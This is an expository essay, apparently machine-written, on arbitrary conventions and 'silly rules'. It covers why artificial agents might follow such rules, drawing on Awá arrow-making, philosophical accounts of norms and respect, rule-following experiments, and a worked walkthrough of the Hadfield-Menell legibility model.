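# Arbitrary conventions and silly rules: why an artificial agent should follow them and how it can tell them from personal quirks

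## What counts as a silly rule, a convention and a quirk

Human groups have many rules of behaviour with no obvious use. People wear black at funerals, eat with the right hand, and cover or bare their heads depending on the building. Breaking such a rule injures nobody, but neighbours may laugh at the offender, keep their distance or refuse to cooperate. These rules matter to research on artificial intelligence because artificial agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) increasingly work among people who follow them. Few of the rules are written down, so an agent has to learn many of them from people's behaviour, much of which is mere habit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) named them "silly rules" and argued that AI systems may need to represent them to fit into human communities.

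### Arrow-making among the Awá

Their main example comes from the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. *Ontology of the self and material culture* (Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, 2010) reports on fieldwork among them between 2005 and 2009. By then many of their older crafts had disappeared and shotguns were spreading, but the men still spent four hours a day or more making and repairing arrows. Each arrow was between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long and fitted to its owner's height. The men sometimes shared the bamboo for the points but not the arrows, which the Awá bury with their owner. They used only dark feathers. They smoked every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and kept the finished arrows warm in smoke unless they had bundled them in the rafters of a hut.

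Some of this may make a better arrow, since smoke could harden and straighten the wood of the shaft. But smoking the feathers seems to add nothing, and the Awá have presumably noticed that cold arrows work too. The men also carried far more arrows than they needed as spares. In one season they took 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and shot only nine, about one in 45, because they killed most of their game with a shotgun.

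One man made his arrows differently, 2.3 metres long and with brightly coloured feathers, and the other villagers mocked him for them. He was also the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village, and the ethnographers describe his arrows as a further sign that he was ceasing to be properly Awá.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who sets a machine to learn arrow-making by watching these men. If the machine copies everything, it will spend hours on steps that do nothing for the arrow, and if it happens to watch the wrong man, the village will laugh at its arrows. Copying only what makes an arrow fly would save time but offend the Awá, because the machine would skip the smoke and use whatever feathers were nearest. The Awá connect fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity. They connect bright feathers, which are used in the headbands and bracelets that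 women prepare for men to wear in religious rituals, with spirits and ancestors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the practices are rules because they lack a function and because of how villagers treated the man who deviated. The lack of function is weak evidence, since people have plenty of useless habits that nobody polices. The man's treatment is better evidence, but in their retelling his arrows differed only in length and colour, so the claim that villagers would also object to unsmoked feathers rests on what fire means to the Awá and not on an observed reaction. It is also unclear how much of the mockery was aimed at the arrows and how much at the man, who had already withdrawn from the other villagers. Hernando and colleagues hold that neither function nor symbolism alone explains the arrows, and that making them is bound up with being an Awá man. The machine therefore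 has to do more than separate useful steps from useless ones, and describing its task takes a finer vocabulary.

### Habits, conventions and norms

A **quirk** is one person's habit or taste, which nobody enforces. If an arrow-maker hums while he ties on the feathers, a machine that learns to hum from him has copied a quirk. One man's taste for bright feathers is also a quirk, but using them breaks a rule, so a machine that learned only from him would copy his taste instead of learning the rule.

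A **shared habit** is something most people in a group do but nobody is sanctioned for not doing. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. Bicchieri's later chapter *Diagnosing Norms* adds using umbrellas in the rain, and calls such patterns customs, which people follow because the behaviour meets their own needs. People follow a fashion because they expect others to follow it. A woman might buy very uncomfortable high heels only because she expects the women in her circle to wear them, but nobody will reprimand her if she turns up in flat shoes. Customs and fashions differ in people's reasons for following them, so an observer who only counted umbrellas and shoes could not tell which was which.

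The fashion is a **convention**, a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before, though another pattern could have served as well. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) turns the first half of this definition into a test. It models a person as something like a language model, which continues the patterns in its memory and present situation. Suppose we replace a fraction *f* of someone's many memories of people doing *a* with memories of people doing *a′*. The person is sensitive to convention if replacing all of them makes *a* less likely and *a′* more likely, and if the probability of *a′* rises steadily with *f*. A woman whose memories of high heels became memories of flat shoes would buy flat shoes, but a man who could no longer remember anyone else's umbrella would still want one because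 he would still get wet.

A **sanction** is any expression of social approval or disapproval, from a smile or a silence to exclusion or a fine. The mockery of the Awá arrow-maker is one example. A sanction can have an effect without reaching its target. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone remarking to a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how people expect a prime minister to act. What counts as a sanction also depends partly on convention. People may recognise ostracism almost everywhere, but a newcomer can miss an offensive hand gesture entirely, because it has force only among those who know it.

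A **social norm** is a rule of behaviour that a community backs with a shared pattern of sanctions. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A generic convention holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers to each other, whereas a family's own way of celebrating birthdays is a convention of narrow scope. Under this definition, the convention is the pattern of sanctioning, so people disapprove of bright feathers because others have disapproved of them before. One person's objection to bright feathers is not enough to make a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms in much the same way, as group rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which show up as common regularities that social sanctions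 and pressure keep in place.

Bicchieri starts from people's beliefs instead. A rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in a population P if enough members of P satisfy two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too (a normative expectation). For some people the second belief suffices by itself. Others also need to believe that those who expect conformity may reward it or punish a breach.

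A norm differs from tooth-brushing because the preference for following it is conditional. Someone who follows a norm of equal division would stop wanting to divide equally if they came to believe that nobody else did so, or that nobody expected it.

The two definitions differ on enforcement, since Bicchieri allows for social norms that nobody enforces. Bicchieri also reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests conflict although all could gain by cooperating. Rules of etiquette and traffic rules count as conventions instead, because following them does not go against self-interest. A rule about the colour of feathers is hard to place in that scheme, because it resembles etiquette but the village enforces it as though something were at stake. The definition by sanctions easily covers such cases, and it is practical for a machine, which can observe mockery but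 not expectations.

Still, an observer who looked only for visible compliance would miss some norms. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with whom they would have to share. A machine that counted acts of sharing among the Ik might find none and conclude that they had no norm of sharing, even though that norm explains their secrecy. Prohibitions raise a similar difficulty. Where a rule against staring at passers-by works, there is no staring to observe, but the absence of staring could also have some other cause.

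### Arbitrary rules and silly rules

An **important rule** is a norm that directly benefits other people when someone follows it. When a driver keeps to the speed limit, for example, everyone else on the road is less likely to have an accident. A **silly rule** is a norm that gives nobody else a direct material benefit when someone follows it. If someone goes bareheaded where the dress code requires a head covering, onlookers may take offence and punish them, but the onlookers are no worse off materially.

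Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the word "silly" partly for its shock value, and they say it is an outsider's label, since the Awá do not find their rules silly. An Awá who believed that bright feathers on a weapon angered the ancestors would say that breaking the rule endangered the whole village, and would class it with the speed limit. The classification depends on the outsider's view of the facts and on a decision not to count offence as a harm. The word "direct" also matters, because in their model silly rules can benefit a group indirectly, by showing its members how reliably people punish violations.

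"Silly" and "arbitrary" mean different things when applied to rules. The content of a rule is arbitrary when another rule would have worked as well, so the whole group could switch to it without losing anything. Leibo and colleagues compare norms in this respect to words. Nothing about the animal makes "dog" the right sound for it, but an English speaker who uses another sound makes a mistake. A rule is silly when one person can break it, while the rest of the group keeps following it, without making anyone else materially worse off.

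The rule about which side of the road to drive on gives opposite answers to these two questions. The side is arbitrary, and *Diagnosing Norms* recounts that the change went smoothly when Sweden's government moved traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. But the rule was not silly, because a Swede who had switched sides alone the day before would have met oncoming traffic head-on. The rule also needs less policing than a dress code does. Bicchieri remarks that the "ought" in "one ought to drive on the right" is prudential and holds for anyone who would rather not kill or be killed. Wearing the wrong clothes carries no risk of a collision, so a dress code has to rely on people's expectations, their sanctions and whatever meaning the clothes have for them.

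The table sorts the examples so far, with a helmet rule added.

| Practice | Would another version have served as well? | Does one person's breach directly cost others? | Do people sanction a breach? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark feathers on Awá arrows | Yes | No | Yes | Convention and silly rule |
| Head covering under a dress code | Usually | No | Yes | Convention and silly rule |
| Driving on the right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Convention and important rule |
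| Speed limit | No, apart from the exact figure | Yes | Yes | Important rule |
| Motorcycle helmet | No | Hardly | Yes, with a fine | Silly rule, by the letter of the definition |
| High heels in a fashionable circle | Yes | No | No | Convention and shared habit |
| Umbrella in the rain | No | No | No | Shared habit |
| Humming over the feathers | Yes | No | No | Quirk |

A rule requiring helmets counts as silly even though it is plainly useful, because a helmet protects the person who wears it and the definition of a silly rule considers only benefits to others. A dress code, however, can be an important rule. For example, requiring bright vests on a building site is important because a vest keeps a crane driver from injuring a colleague.

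An agent that moves to a new country should expect differences wherever the content of a rule is arbitrary, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. The side of the road people drive on differs between Britain and France for no reason that a driver today need care about, but following the local rule matters a great deal in both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that important rules probably vary between places only where something causes them to, whereas silly rules may vary for any reason or none. That holds for the rule against speeding but not for the side of the road.

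### Rewards, demonstrations and inferred rewards

Whether a machine adopts the custom of smoking feathers depends on how its designers have told it what to do. The oldest way is to give it a **reward**, a number that a program assigns to the agent's latest action, high for success and low or negative for failure. For an arrow-making machine, it might be the accuracy of a test shot minus a small penalty for each hour of work. Rewards are hard to write well. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall a cleaning robot from the safety literature of 2016, which was supposed to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put mobile phones aside for their owners. A reward for an empty floor is simple to specify, but it would lead the robot to throw away the phones too. They add that agents built on language models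 largely avoid this problem, since such a model already has common knowledge about wrappers and phones, and designers can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. That instruction will presumably help less with customs that people have written little about, such as smoking feathers.

**Reinforcement learning** trains an agent by trial and error on a reward. The agent starts with a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It acts and receives a reward r₀, acts again and receives r₁, and so on. The training program then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely, and repeats the cycle, often millions of times. It usually tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent trained this way on accuracy and working time would soon stop smoking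 the feathers, because smoking them takes time and doesn't make the arrow fly better. Leibo and colleagues object to fixing this by scoring a villager's frown as a negative reward, because they consider a sanction a different kind of thing. They argue that a reward is a quantity that comes from outside and acts on the agent that receives it, whereas a sanction is a message whose meaning people have to learn, and bystanders learn from it too. They consider learning from sanctions on other people a hard case for standard reinforcement learning.

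**Learning from demonstrations** uses no reward. A demonstration is a record of someone carrying out a task, such as a film of an Awá man making an arrow. In the simplest version, the training program splits the record into pairs of situations and actions, then adjusts the agent until it produces the same actions in the same situations. Language models learn most of what they know in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of text that people have written. An agent trained on the film will smoke the feathers as the man did, and will also hum if he hummed, because the training program scores it only on how well it matches the record, regardless of why he took each step.

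**Inverse reinforcement learning**, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, is a way to infer the purpose behind the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour, whereas the inverse method starts with demonstrations and searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would earn at least as high an expected total as any alternative. The agent can then pursue that reward in situations the demonstrator never faced, such as when the usual bamboo runs out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine that a machine using this method might work out which steps contribute to a working arrow and keep only those. Its designer presumably wanted this, but it would break the Awá's rules. The same film also fits a reward on which Awá men simply like their arrows warm, since more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Neither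 reward accounts for the mockery, which happens elsewhere in the village after the arrow is finished.

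## What an agent loses by ignoring an arbitrary rule

A machine that skipped smoking its arrows would finish them sooner, and they would fly just as well. Whether it has lost anything depends on the people around it. An agent that ignores an arbitrary rule may get in the way of people who follow it, provoke sanctions, or treat people with disrespect. These reasons to comply are independent, and not all of them apply to a machine as they do to a person.

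### Coordination

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each keeps to their own right or their own left. If both make the same choice, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, they block each other and each gets 0. When a share *p* of the people in the building keep right, someone who keeps right passes with probability *p* and someone who keeps left passes with probability 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better whenever *p* is above one half. If 95% keep right, an agent that keeps left passes 5% of the time. The same agent would pass 95% of the time in a building where 95% kept left, so keeping left is no worse in itself.

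The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on games of this kind in *Convention* (1969). He calls a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation a convention if almost everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have served, and all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People don't need to have agreed to a convention, because precedent can sustain it. If people kept right yesterday, each expects the others to keep right today and so has a reason to do the same, which sets a precedent for tomorrow. Keeping right is then an equilibrium, a pattern from which nobody gains by departing alone, as keeping left would be if everyone did that instead.

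Leibo and colleagues, who explain conventions by precedent, object that payoff-based theories depend on numbers the modeller has to make up, and that a small change in the order of those numbers can overturn the result. The corridor game is fairly safe from this objection as long as the majority is large. Suppose a robot's sensors work better on the left, so that passing on the left is worth *L* to it instead of 1. If 95% keep right, the robot does better by keeping left only if 0.05 × *L* is more than 0.95, so *L* would have to exceed 19. If only 55% kept right, an *L* of 1.25 would be enough.

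This argument applies equally to machines, because a delivery robot on the wrong side of a corridor blocks the way regardless of what it feels or what people think of it. The figure of 5% assumes that people treat the robot like anyone else. If they learned that it kept left, they might step aside for it, but then its choice would inconvenience them. The robot does not need to know whether keeping right is a norm or only a shared habit, since keeping left would lead to collisions in either case. If it watched five people and copied the majority, it would choose the right-hand side more than 99% of the time.

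Feathers, like dress codes, carry no risk of a collision, so an agent that cared only about coordination could ignore silly rules altogether.

### Sanctions

Silly rules begin to matter to such an agent when people punish breaches. Let *c* be the cost of following the rule on one occasion, *q* the chance that a breach meets with a sanction, and *s* the size of the sanction, all in units of the agent's reward. Following the rule costs *c* for certain, and breaking it costs *q* × *s* on average. An agent that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore comply when

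*c* < *q* × *s*.

Suppose that smoking an arrow's feathers takes the machine 1 unit of working time, that villagers notice and object to four unsmoked arrows in ten, and that each objection is as bad for the machine as losing 5 units. The expected sanction for an unsmoked arrow is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, which is more than the 1 unit that smoking takes, so the machine should smoke the feathers. If the villagers noticed only one arrow in ten, the expected sanction would fall to 0.5 units and the machine should skip the smoking.

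The inequality applies only if following the rule protects the agent from sanctions, which may not be true for an outsider. If the villagers disliked the machine and objected even to three in ten of its properly smoked arrows, smoking would only lower the chance of a sanction from 0.4 to 0.3. This would reduce the machine's expected loss from sanctions by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than it loses by smoking the arrow. An outsider has little reason to learn a group's rules if the group sanctions it whatever it does.

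Sanctions also vary greatly in size. A jeer is over in a moment, but an agent excluded from cooperation loses every later exchange, so exclusion is often the largest sanction a group has. Suppose that working with the villagers is worth 1 a day and that the agent values each day at 0.95 of the day before (the γ of reinforcement learning). Permanent exclusion then loses it 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A one-in-ten chance of exclusion is therefore an expected loss of 2, which outweighs a certain loss of 1. Exclusion can also be easy for the group, since refusing to deal with someone usually takes less effort and risk than a fight.

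The inequality does not depend on what the rule achieves. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) used a model of evolving strategies to show that punishment can stabilise almost any costly behaviour if the penalties are heavy enough, whether or not the group gains from it.

It is hard to explain why anyone punishes rule-breakers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing burdens the punisher but benefits the whole group, so people who comply but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. In Boyd and Richerson's model, members who punish rule-breakers also punish anyone who fails to punish. Enforcing the rule, like complying with it, is then worthwhile when the expected sanction exceeds the burden. If rebuking someone lowers the speaker's payoff by 0.5, and staying silent carries a 40% risk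 of a sanction that lowers it by 5, the speaker does better to speak up. Once nearly everyone complies, members rarely have to rebuke anyone, so enforcement burdens them little. The numbers would be the same whether a village required bright feathers or dark ones, and the same mechanism can keep harmful customs in place.

Henrich and Boyd call solutions of this kind unsatisfactory, and it seems doubtful that villagers would punish a neighbour for failing to laugh at someone's feathers. The result also addresses only whether a rule lasts once most people enforce it, not how the rule arose. But a newcomer usually meets rules that already exist, and the uselessness of such a rule is no evidence that breaking it is safe.

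A newcomer also can't rely on strangers to overlook a breach just because they will never meet again. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish those who fail to cooperate even in one-off encounters. But refusing to cooperate does more harm than carrying an odd arrow, so people may be less ready to punish strangers over silly rules.

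Mockery alone would not harm a machine that cannot feel shame, unless its designers had made mockery count in its reward. Exclusion would still harm it, because an arrow-making machine cannot make arrows if nobody brings it bamboo, and an owner whose neighbours complain may switch it off. When the designers estimate *s*, they should therefore count lost cooperation and leave out hurt feelings. The machine should still detect mockery, because it may be a sign that exclusion will follow.

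### Compliance without enforcement

People often follow rules when the inequality gives them no reason to. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, removed every sanction and every effect on others to see who would still follow a pointless rule. Their experiments had 14,034 participants, most of them recruited between 2014 and 2018 on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

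In the main task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Each started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit per second. Participants read in the instructions that the fastest movers would earn the most and that they could pass the light whenever they liked, but that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds. They acted alone and anonymously, and no one else gained or lost by what they did. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

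Of 4,970 participants, 70.0% waited at a red light. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn, which made the cost of waiting hard to overlook, and 57.8% of them waited. The habit of stopping at red lights probably explains little of this, because 59.7% of 1,251 participants also waited in an abstract version, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

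Gächter and colleagues also found that people expected others to disapprove of breaking the rule, though it had no purpose. Of 99 people who had not done the task, nearly 80% thought that most people would find waiting very appropriate, and 90% thought that most would find jumping the light somewhat or very inappropriate. Among other participants, the share who said they would wait rose from 28.5% if no more than a fifth of people waited to 56% if more than four fifths did. About 20% would wait in every case and 34% in none. The share who would wait also rose, from 35.2% to 56.0%, as more people disapproved of jumping the light.

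Another set of experiments can be used to test the compliance inequality. The researchers first ran the task with no consequences for breaking the rule. They then added a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross that would be cancelled if the participant broke the rule, and then added a risk that the software would take all of a rule-breaker's earnings.

| Condition | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| No consequences for anyone | 55% |
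| A breach cancels the donation | 61% |
| Donation, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| Donation, and a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

If we set a rule-breaker's earnings at 1, waiting cost roughly 0.5 and the sanction was 1. At the smaller risk of sanction, jumping the light had an expected penalty of 0.1, less than the cost of waiting, so someone who cared only about money should have jumped. At the larger risk, the expected penalty was 0.9, and the same person should have waited. This comparison correctly predicts that the smaller risk would make almost no difference to behavior and the larger risk would make a large one. It poorly predicts how many people waited, since most did so even at the smaller risk and more than a fifth jumped the light at the larger one.

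Gächter and colleagues attribute most of the compliance to respect for rules as such and to people's expectations of one another. One objection is that the participants were only doing what the experimenter asked. The researchers accept this and reply that any rule requires a certain behaviour. Their answer is reasonable for laws and instructions, but nobody announces a rule such as the one about dark feathers, and people may feel less bound by a rule they had to work out for themselves. The experiments also tested only a rule that required patience, mostly on one online workforce in the United States.

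An agent that modelled people as weighing only sanctions would still predict their behaviour badly. It would expect them to drop any rule that nobody enforced, and it would not expect them to disapprove when it broke such a rule itself. People might also copy the agent's rule-breaking. When participants did the task a second time without seeing anyone else, 77.2% waited. Others saw circles on their screens that replayed earlier participants' moves. In groups of two or more of these peers, a single rule-breaker lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, and when all six of six peers broke the rule, compliance fell to 55%. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) again found that violations trigger further violations. Participants in both studies were reacting to other people, so we don't know whether they would copy a machine.

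A machine may lack part of what makes people comply. The participants who described themselves as prone to shame followed the rule more often, so a designer cannot assume that a machine will become as willing to comply just by working under the same rules.

### Respect

The fact that people follow a rule does not show that they have good reason to. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished two uses of "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train and then learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice, because it depended on what he wanted. Rules of etiquette apply whatever a person wants. An invitation in the third person should be answered in the third person, even by someone who has good grounds to ignore the rule or does not care about it. In Foot's other example, a club secretary who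 tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow.

Yet a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to obey it. Foot held that etiquette has no "automatic reason-giving force", and that a man might be right to deny he had any reason to do "what's done". He would have a reason only if obeying served some aim of his, such as staying on good terms with the other members. A machine rewarded only for the accuracy of its arrows is in much the same position. The villagers can truly say that it should have used dark feathers, but its reward gives it no reason to do so.

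Foot's larger purpose was to argue that moral judgments, like rules of etiquette, do not by themselves give people reasons to act. Women in Parenthesis (2021), in an article for teachers, notes that Foot later rejected this comparison. Her change of mind does not show that etiquette gives such reasons, though, since morality might give them even if table manners do not.

A more direct answer to Foot is that manners are part of morality. Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues that we acknowledge other people's worth indirectly when we let their aims limit our own, and directly when we are polite to them. Buss imagines a community in which everyone leaves everyone else free to choose and act. Someone there who examined her fingernails whenever another person tried to talk to her would still be disrespecting them, because she would be implying that their feelings did not matter.

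Buss borrows an example from David Hume to show how an arbitrary rule can acquire moral weight. A Spanish host leaves the house before his guest to show that the guest is master of it. In other countries the host leaves last, also as a mark of regard. Either order would work, but once a country has adopted one, a host who follows the other may well offend. Buss concludes that we are no freer to be rude than to break a promise, although a more urgent duty, such as saving a life, can override either.

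Buss's defense of courtesy does not cover every arbitrary rule, since Buss does not claim that every item in a code of etiquette expresses respect. It is hard to say whom an Awá man would slight by not smoking the feathers on his arrows, because an arrow, unlike a greeting, is not addressed to anyone.

In *Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Dale Dorsey objects that respect doesn't fully explain our reasons to follow even ordinary manners. A foreign guest who gets the table customs wrong doesn't make any sensible host doubt their own worth, but the guest still had reason to learn the customs. Dorsey also compares two concerts. A listener who cheers after a solo by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins gets a grateful nod, but if he cheers in the same spirit partway through a piece by the classical pianist Glenn Gould, the staff show him out. His attitude to both musicians is the same,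 so Dorsey infers that only the convention makes the difference. He concludes that we have reason to follow a convention because it is what people do, and that this reason need not be moral.

Buss can fairly reply to the concert example that the same act can show regard in one hall and disregard in another, just as going out first does in different countries. The foreign guest is the harder case for her. But Dorsey's view does not answer Foot either, because Foot's man already knows what is done and asks why he should care, and Dorsey holds that no further explanation is needed.

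Laura Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, offers an explanation that does not depend on what each rule expresses. She starts from the reasons people usually give for following norms, such as avoiding harm, meeting others' expectations and not free-riding on their efforts. These reasons often support doing what a norm requires, but they lapse when circumstances change. Ignoring a traffic rule on an empty road endangers no one, and a waiter who knows that a customer never tips does not expect a tip. Valentini nevertheless feels bound to take her shoes off in a Hindu temple even if they are brand new and have never touched the street. She attributes this obligation to the commitments of the people who keep the norm.

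A commitment, in a sense that Valentini takes from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, is a lasting intention around which someone organises part of their life. A norm exists where enough people are publicly committed to having a requirement serve as a general standard. According to Valentini, we have an obligation to respect other people's commitments if three conditions hold:

1. The commitments are authentic, which means that people would not feel alienated from them on reflection. Coercion or brainwashing can defeat this condition.
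2. They are morally permissible.
3. Respecting them does not cost us too much.

Even then, more important considerations can override the obligation. On this view, a visitor to the Awá could owe it to the villagers to smoke the feathers even if nobody would ever find out. Under the compliance inequality, the visitor would have no reason to smoke them in that case, because there would be no risk of a sanction to outweigh the effort.

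In an earlier paper, *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini tests the idea on cases where breaking a convention would harm nobody. Late one night her German father-in-law stopped at a red light in a village, with no car, pedestrian or camera in sight. Valentini admits that this case is weak support, because many Germans would say he did right and most southern Italians would put it down to rigidity. A better case is a family at a campsite who use a neighbour's barbecue while he is out for the day, then clean it and put it back without his ever noticing. Most people would probably agree that the family did something slightly wrong, although nobody is worse off and a different rule about borrowing would have been just as acceptable. This suggests that a convention can give people a claim that others violate by breaking it. It does not show that the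 claim rests on the commitments of everyone who supports the convention, since one could also say that the family wronged only the owner. In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt doubts that there is any general duty to honour other people's convictions, or that Valentini has specified its conditions informatively.

Buss and Valentini write about what persons owe one another, and only part of their case applies to a machine. For Buss, treating people with respect means acting in a way that acknowledges their dignity, and doing so because they have it. A robot can go through a door in the right order, but it meets only the first half of this definition unless it can also act for that reason. Buss adds that being immune to embarrassment, shame or remorse about discourtesy "is not a moral option", but a machine that cannot feel any of these is hardly choosing indifference. It may be closer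 to the small children in Buss's discussion, who say harsh things to each other but are not yet full moral agents. People might then take less offence at its rudeness and less pleasure in its courtesy, since Buss thinks the pleasure depends on what the recipient believes the gesture expresses.

The people who build and deploy the robot are clearly agents who can respect or disregard other people's commitments. If Valentini is right, a company that sends a robot into a temple owes the worshippers some attention to their rules, whether or not the robot owes them anything. The condition that following the rules not be too burdensome may be easier for a robot to meet than for a human visitor, since a robot that has to wait or take a longer route loses time but suffers no discomfort.

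People would partly decide whether a machine could ever have standing in a community. Leibo and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that taking part in a political community depends on recognition by its members as well as on an agent's own properties, and that people would have to recognise an AI system's behaviour as social and appropriate. If a machine ignored local customs because it had no standing, people would have less reason to grant it standing.

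## What a group gains from rules that have no direct effect

Every human society has many silly rules, though a group would seem to save a good deal of effort by enforcing only its important ones. Villagers who mock a man for his bright feathers, for example, work to enforce a rule that benefits none of them directly.

Groups may gain nothing from silly rules. Leibo and colleagues argue that any pattern of disapproval can become conventional, so norms need not be fair or efficient. This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. On this view, silly rules need no further explanation.

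Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that silly rules give people practice in enforcing rules. They accept that silly rules may also be an easy way to signal who belongs to a group, but they think there are too many such rules for this to be the full explanation. The 2018 paper on silly rules had instead proposed that these rules let people see how reliably their group punishes violations. Both proposals rest on computer models.

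### A round of the legibility model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a system of rules legible when people can easily tell from what they see whether others are enforcing it. The word comes from robotics, where it describes movements that make an intention easy to read. In their model, the members of a group all know the rules and meet in pairs again and again. Each meeting falls under one rule, and an outsider, the "scofflaw", will break that rule if he can get away with it. Every member is permanently either a punisher, who always punishes a breach, or a non-punisher, who never does. The share of punishers is *θ*, and nobody knows it exactly. A round has seven steps:

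1. Each member decides whether to take part. Staying out pays 0.
2. Those who take part form random pairs, and each pair draws a rule at random.
3. Every punisher pays a cost *c* to signal that they will punish a breach, and the others see the signal.
4. Chance makes one member of each pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. Everyone learns whether the rule is silly or important.
6. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
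7. Under an important rule, the victim gains *R* if the scofflaw obeyed and loses *R* if he did not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets nothing either way.

Nobody in this model ever has to punish anyone, because scofflaws break rules only where no punishment would follow. Members learn about enforcement from the signals alone. (The payoff formulas printed in the paper give a punishing bystander *c* as a gain, but the text around them makes clear that signalling is a cost.)

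Whether belonging to the group is worthwhile depends on *θ*, the share of members who are punishers. Under an important rule, a victim gets *θR* − (1 − *θ*)*R* = (2*θ* − 1)*R* on average, which is positive only if more than half are punishers. The simulations set *R* at 1. With 60% punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average, so a member who is the victim half the time gains 0.1 per important interaction. With 40% punishers, the same member loses 0.1. People should therefore stay in the 60% group and leave the 40% group, but they first have to find out which group they are in.

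Each member starts with a belief about *θ* in the form of a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *α* and *β*. They work roughly like a tally of the punishers and non-punishers the member has already met. The member's estimate of *θ* is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Meeting a punisher adds 1 to *α*, and meeting a non-punisher adds 1 to *β*. The standard deviation, which measures how unsure the member is, equals

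√( *αβ* / ((*α* + *β*)² (*α* + *β* + 1)) ).

A member with the belief Beta(1.2, 0.8) estimates *θ* at 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.28, so the member has little idea whether *θ* is above one half. Ten observations with six punishers change the belief to Beta(7.2, 4.8), which leaves the estimate at 0.6 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.14. A single observation of a punisher would have produced Beta(2.2, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.22.

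A single observation can also mislead. If the one person a member observes is a non-punisher, the estimate drops to 0.4 and the group looks worth leaving. In a group with 60% punishers, this happens 40% of the time. After ten observations, the estimate would be below one half only about 17% of the time, and after a hundred, only about 2%.

Silly rules supply these extra observations. Members learn as much from a partner's signal under a dress code as under a speed limit, but the victim loses nothing if someone breaks the dress code. At a rule density *d* of 0.9, nine interactions in ten fall under silly rules, so members see about ten signals for every important interaction, compared with one at a density of 0.

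### What the extra observations are worth

The comparison is fair only if silly rules don't crowd out important ones. In the model they come on top, so that a dense group has more interactions in the same stretch of time and just as many important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues achieve this by adjusting the discount factor *γ*. For a group with density *d* they replace it with

*γ*_d = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *γ*).

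With *γ* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.9, the new factor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995. Since 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95, ten interactions in the dense group reduce the value of a reward by about as much as one interaction does in a group without silly rules. The total value of all future important interactions is also the same. Without silly rules, it is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the average payoff of one important interaction. In the dense group, only one interaction in ten is important, so the total is 0.1/(1 − 0.995) = 20 times that payoff.

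A member who leaves with good reason never comes back, because they observe nothing new outside the group that could change their mind. Leaving a good group too early is therefore a serious mistake, but so is staying too long in a bad one.

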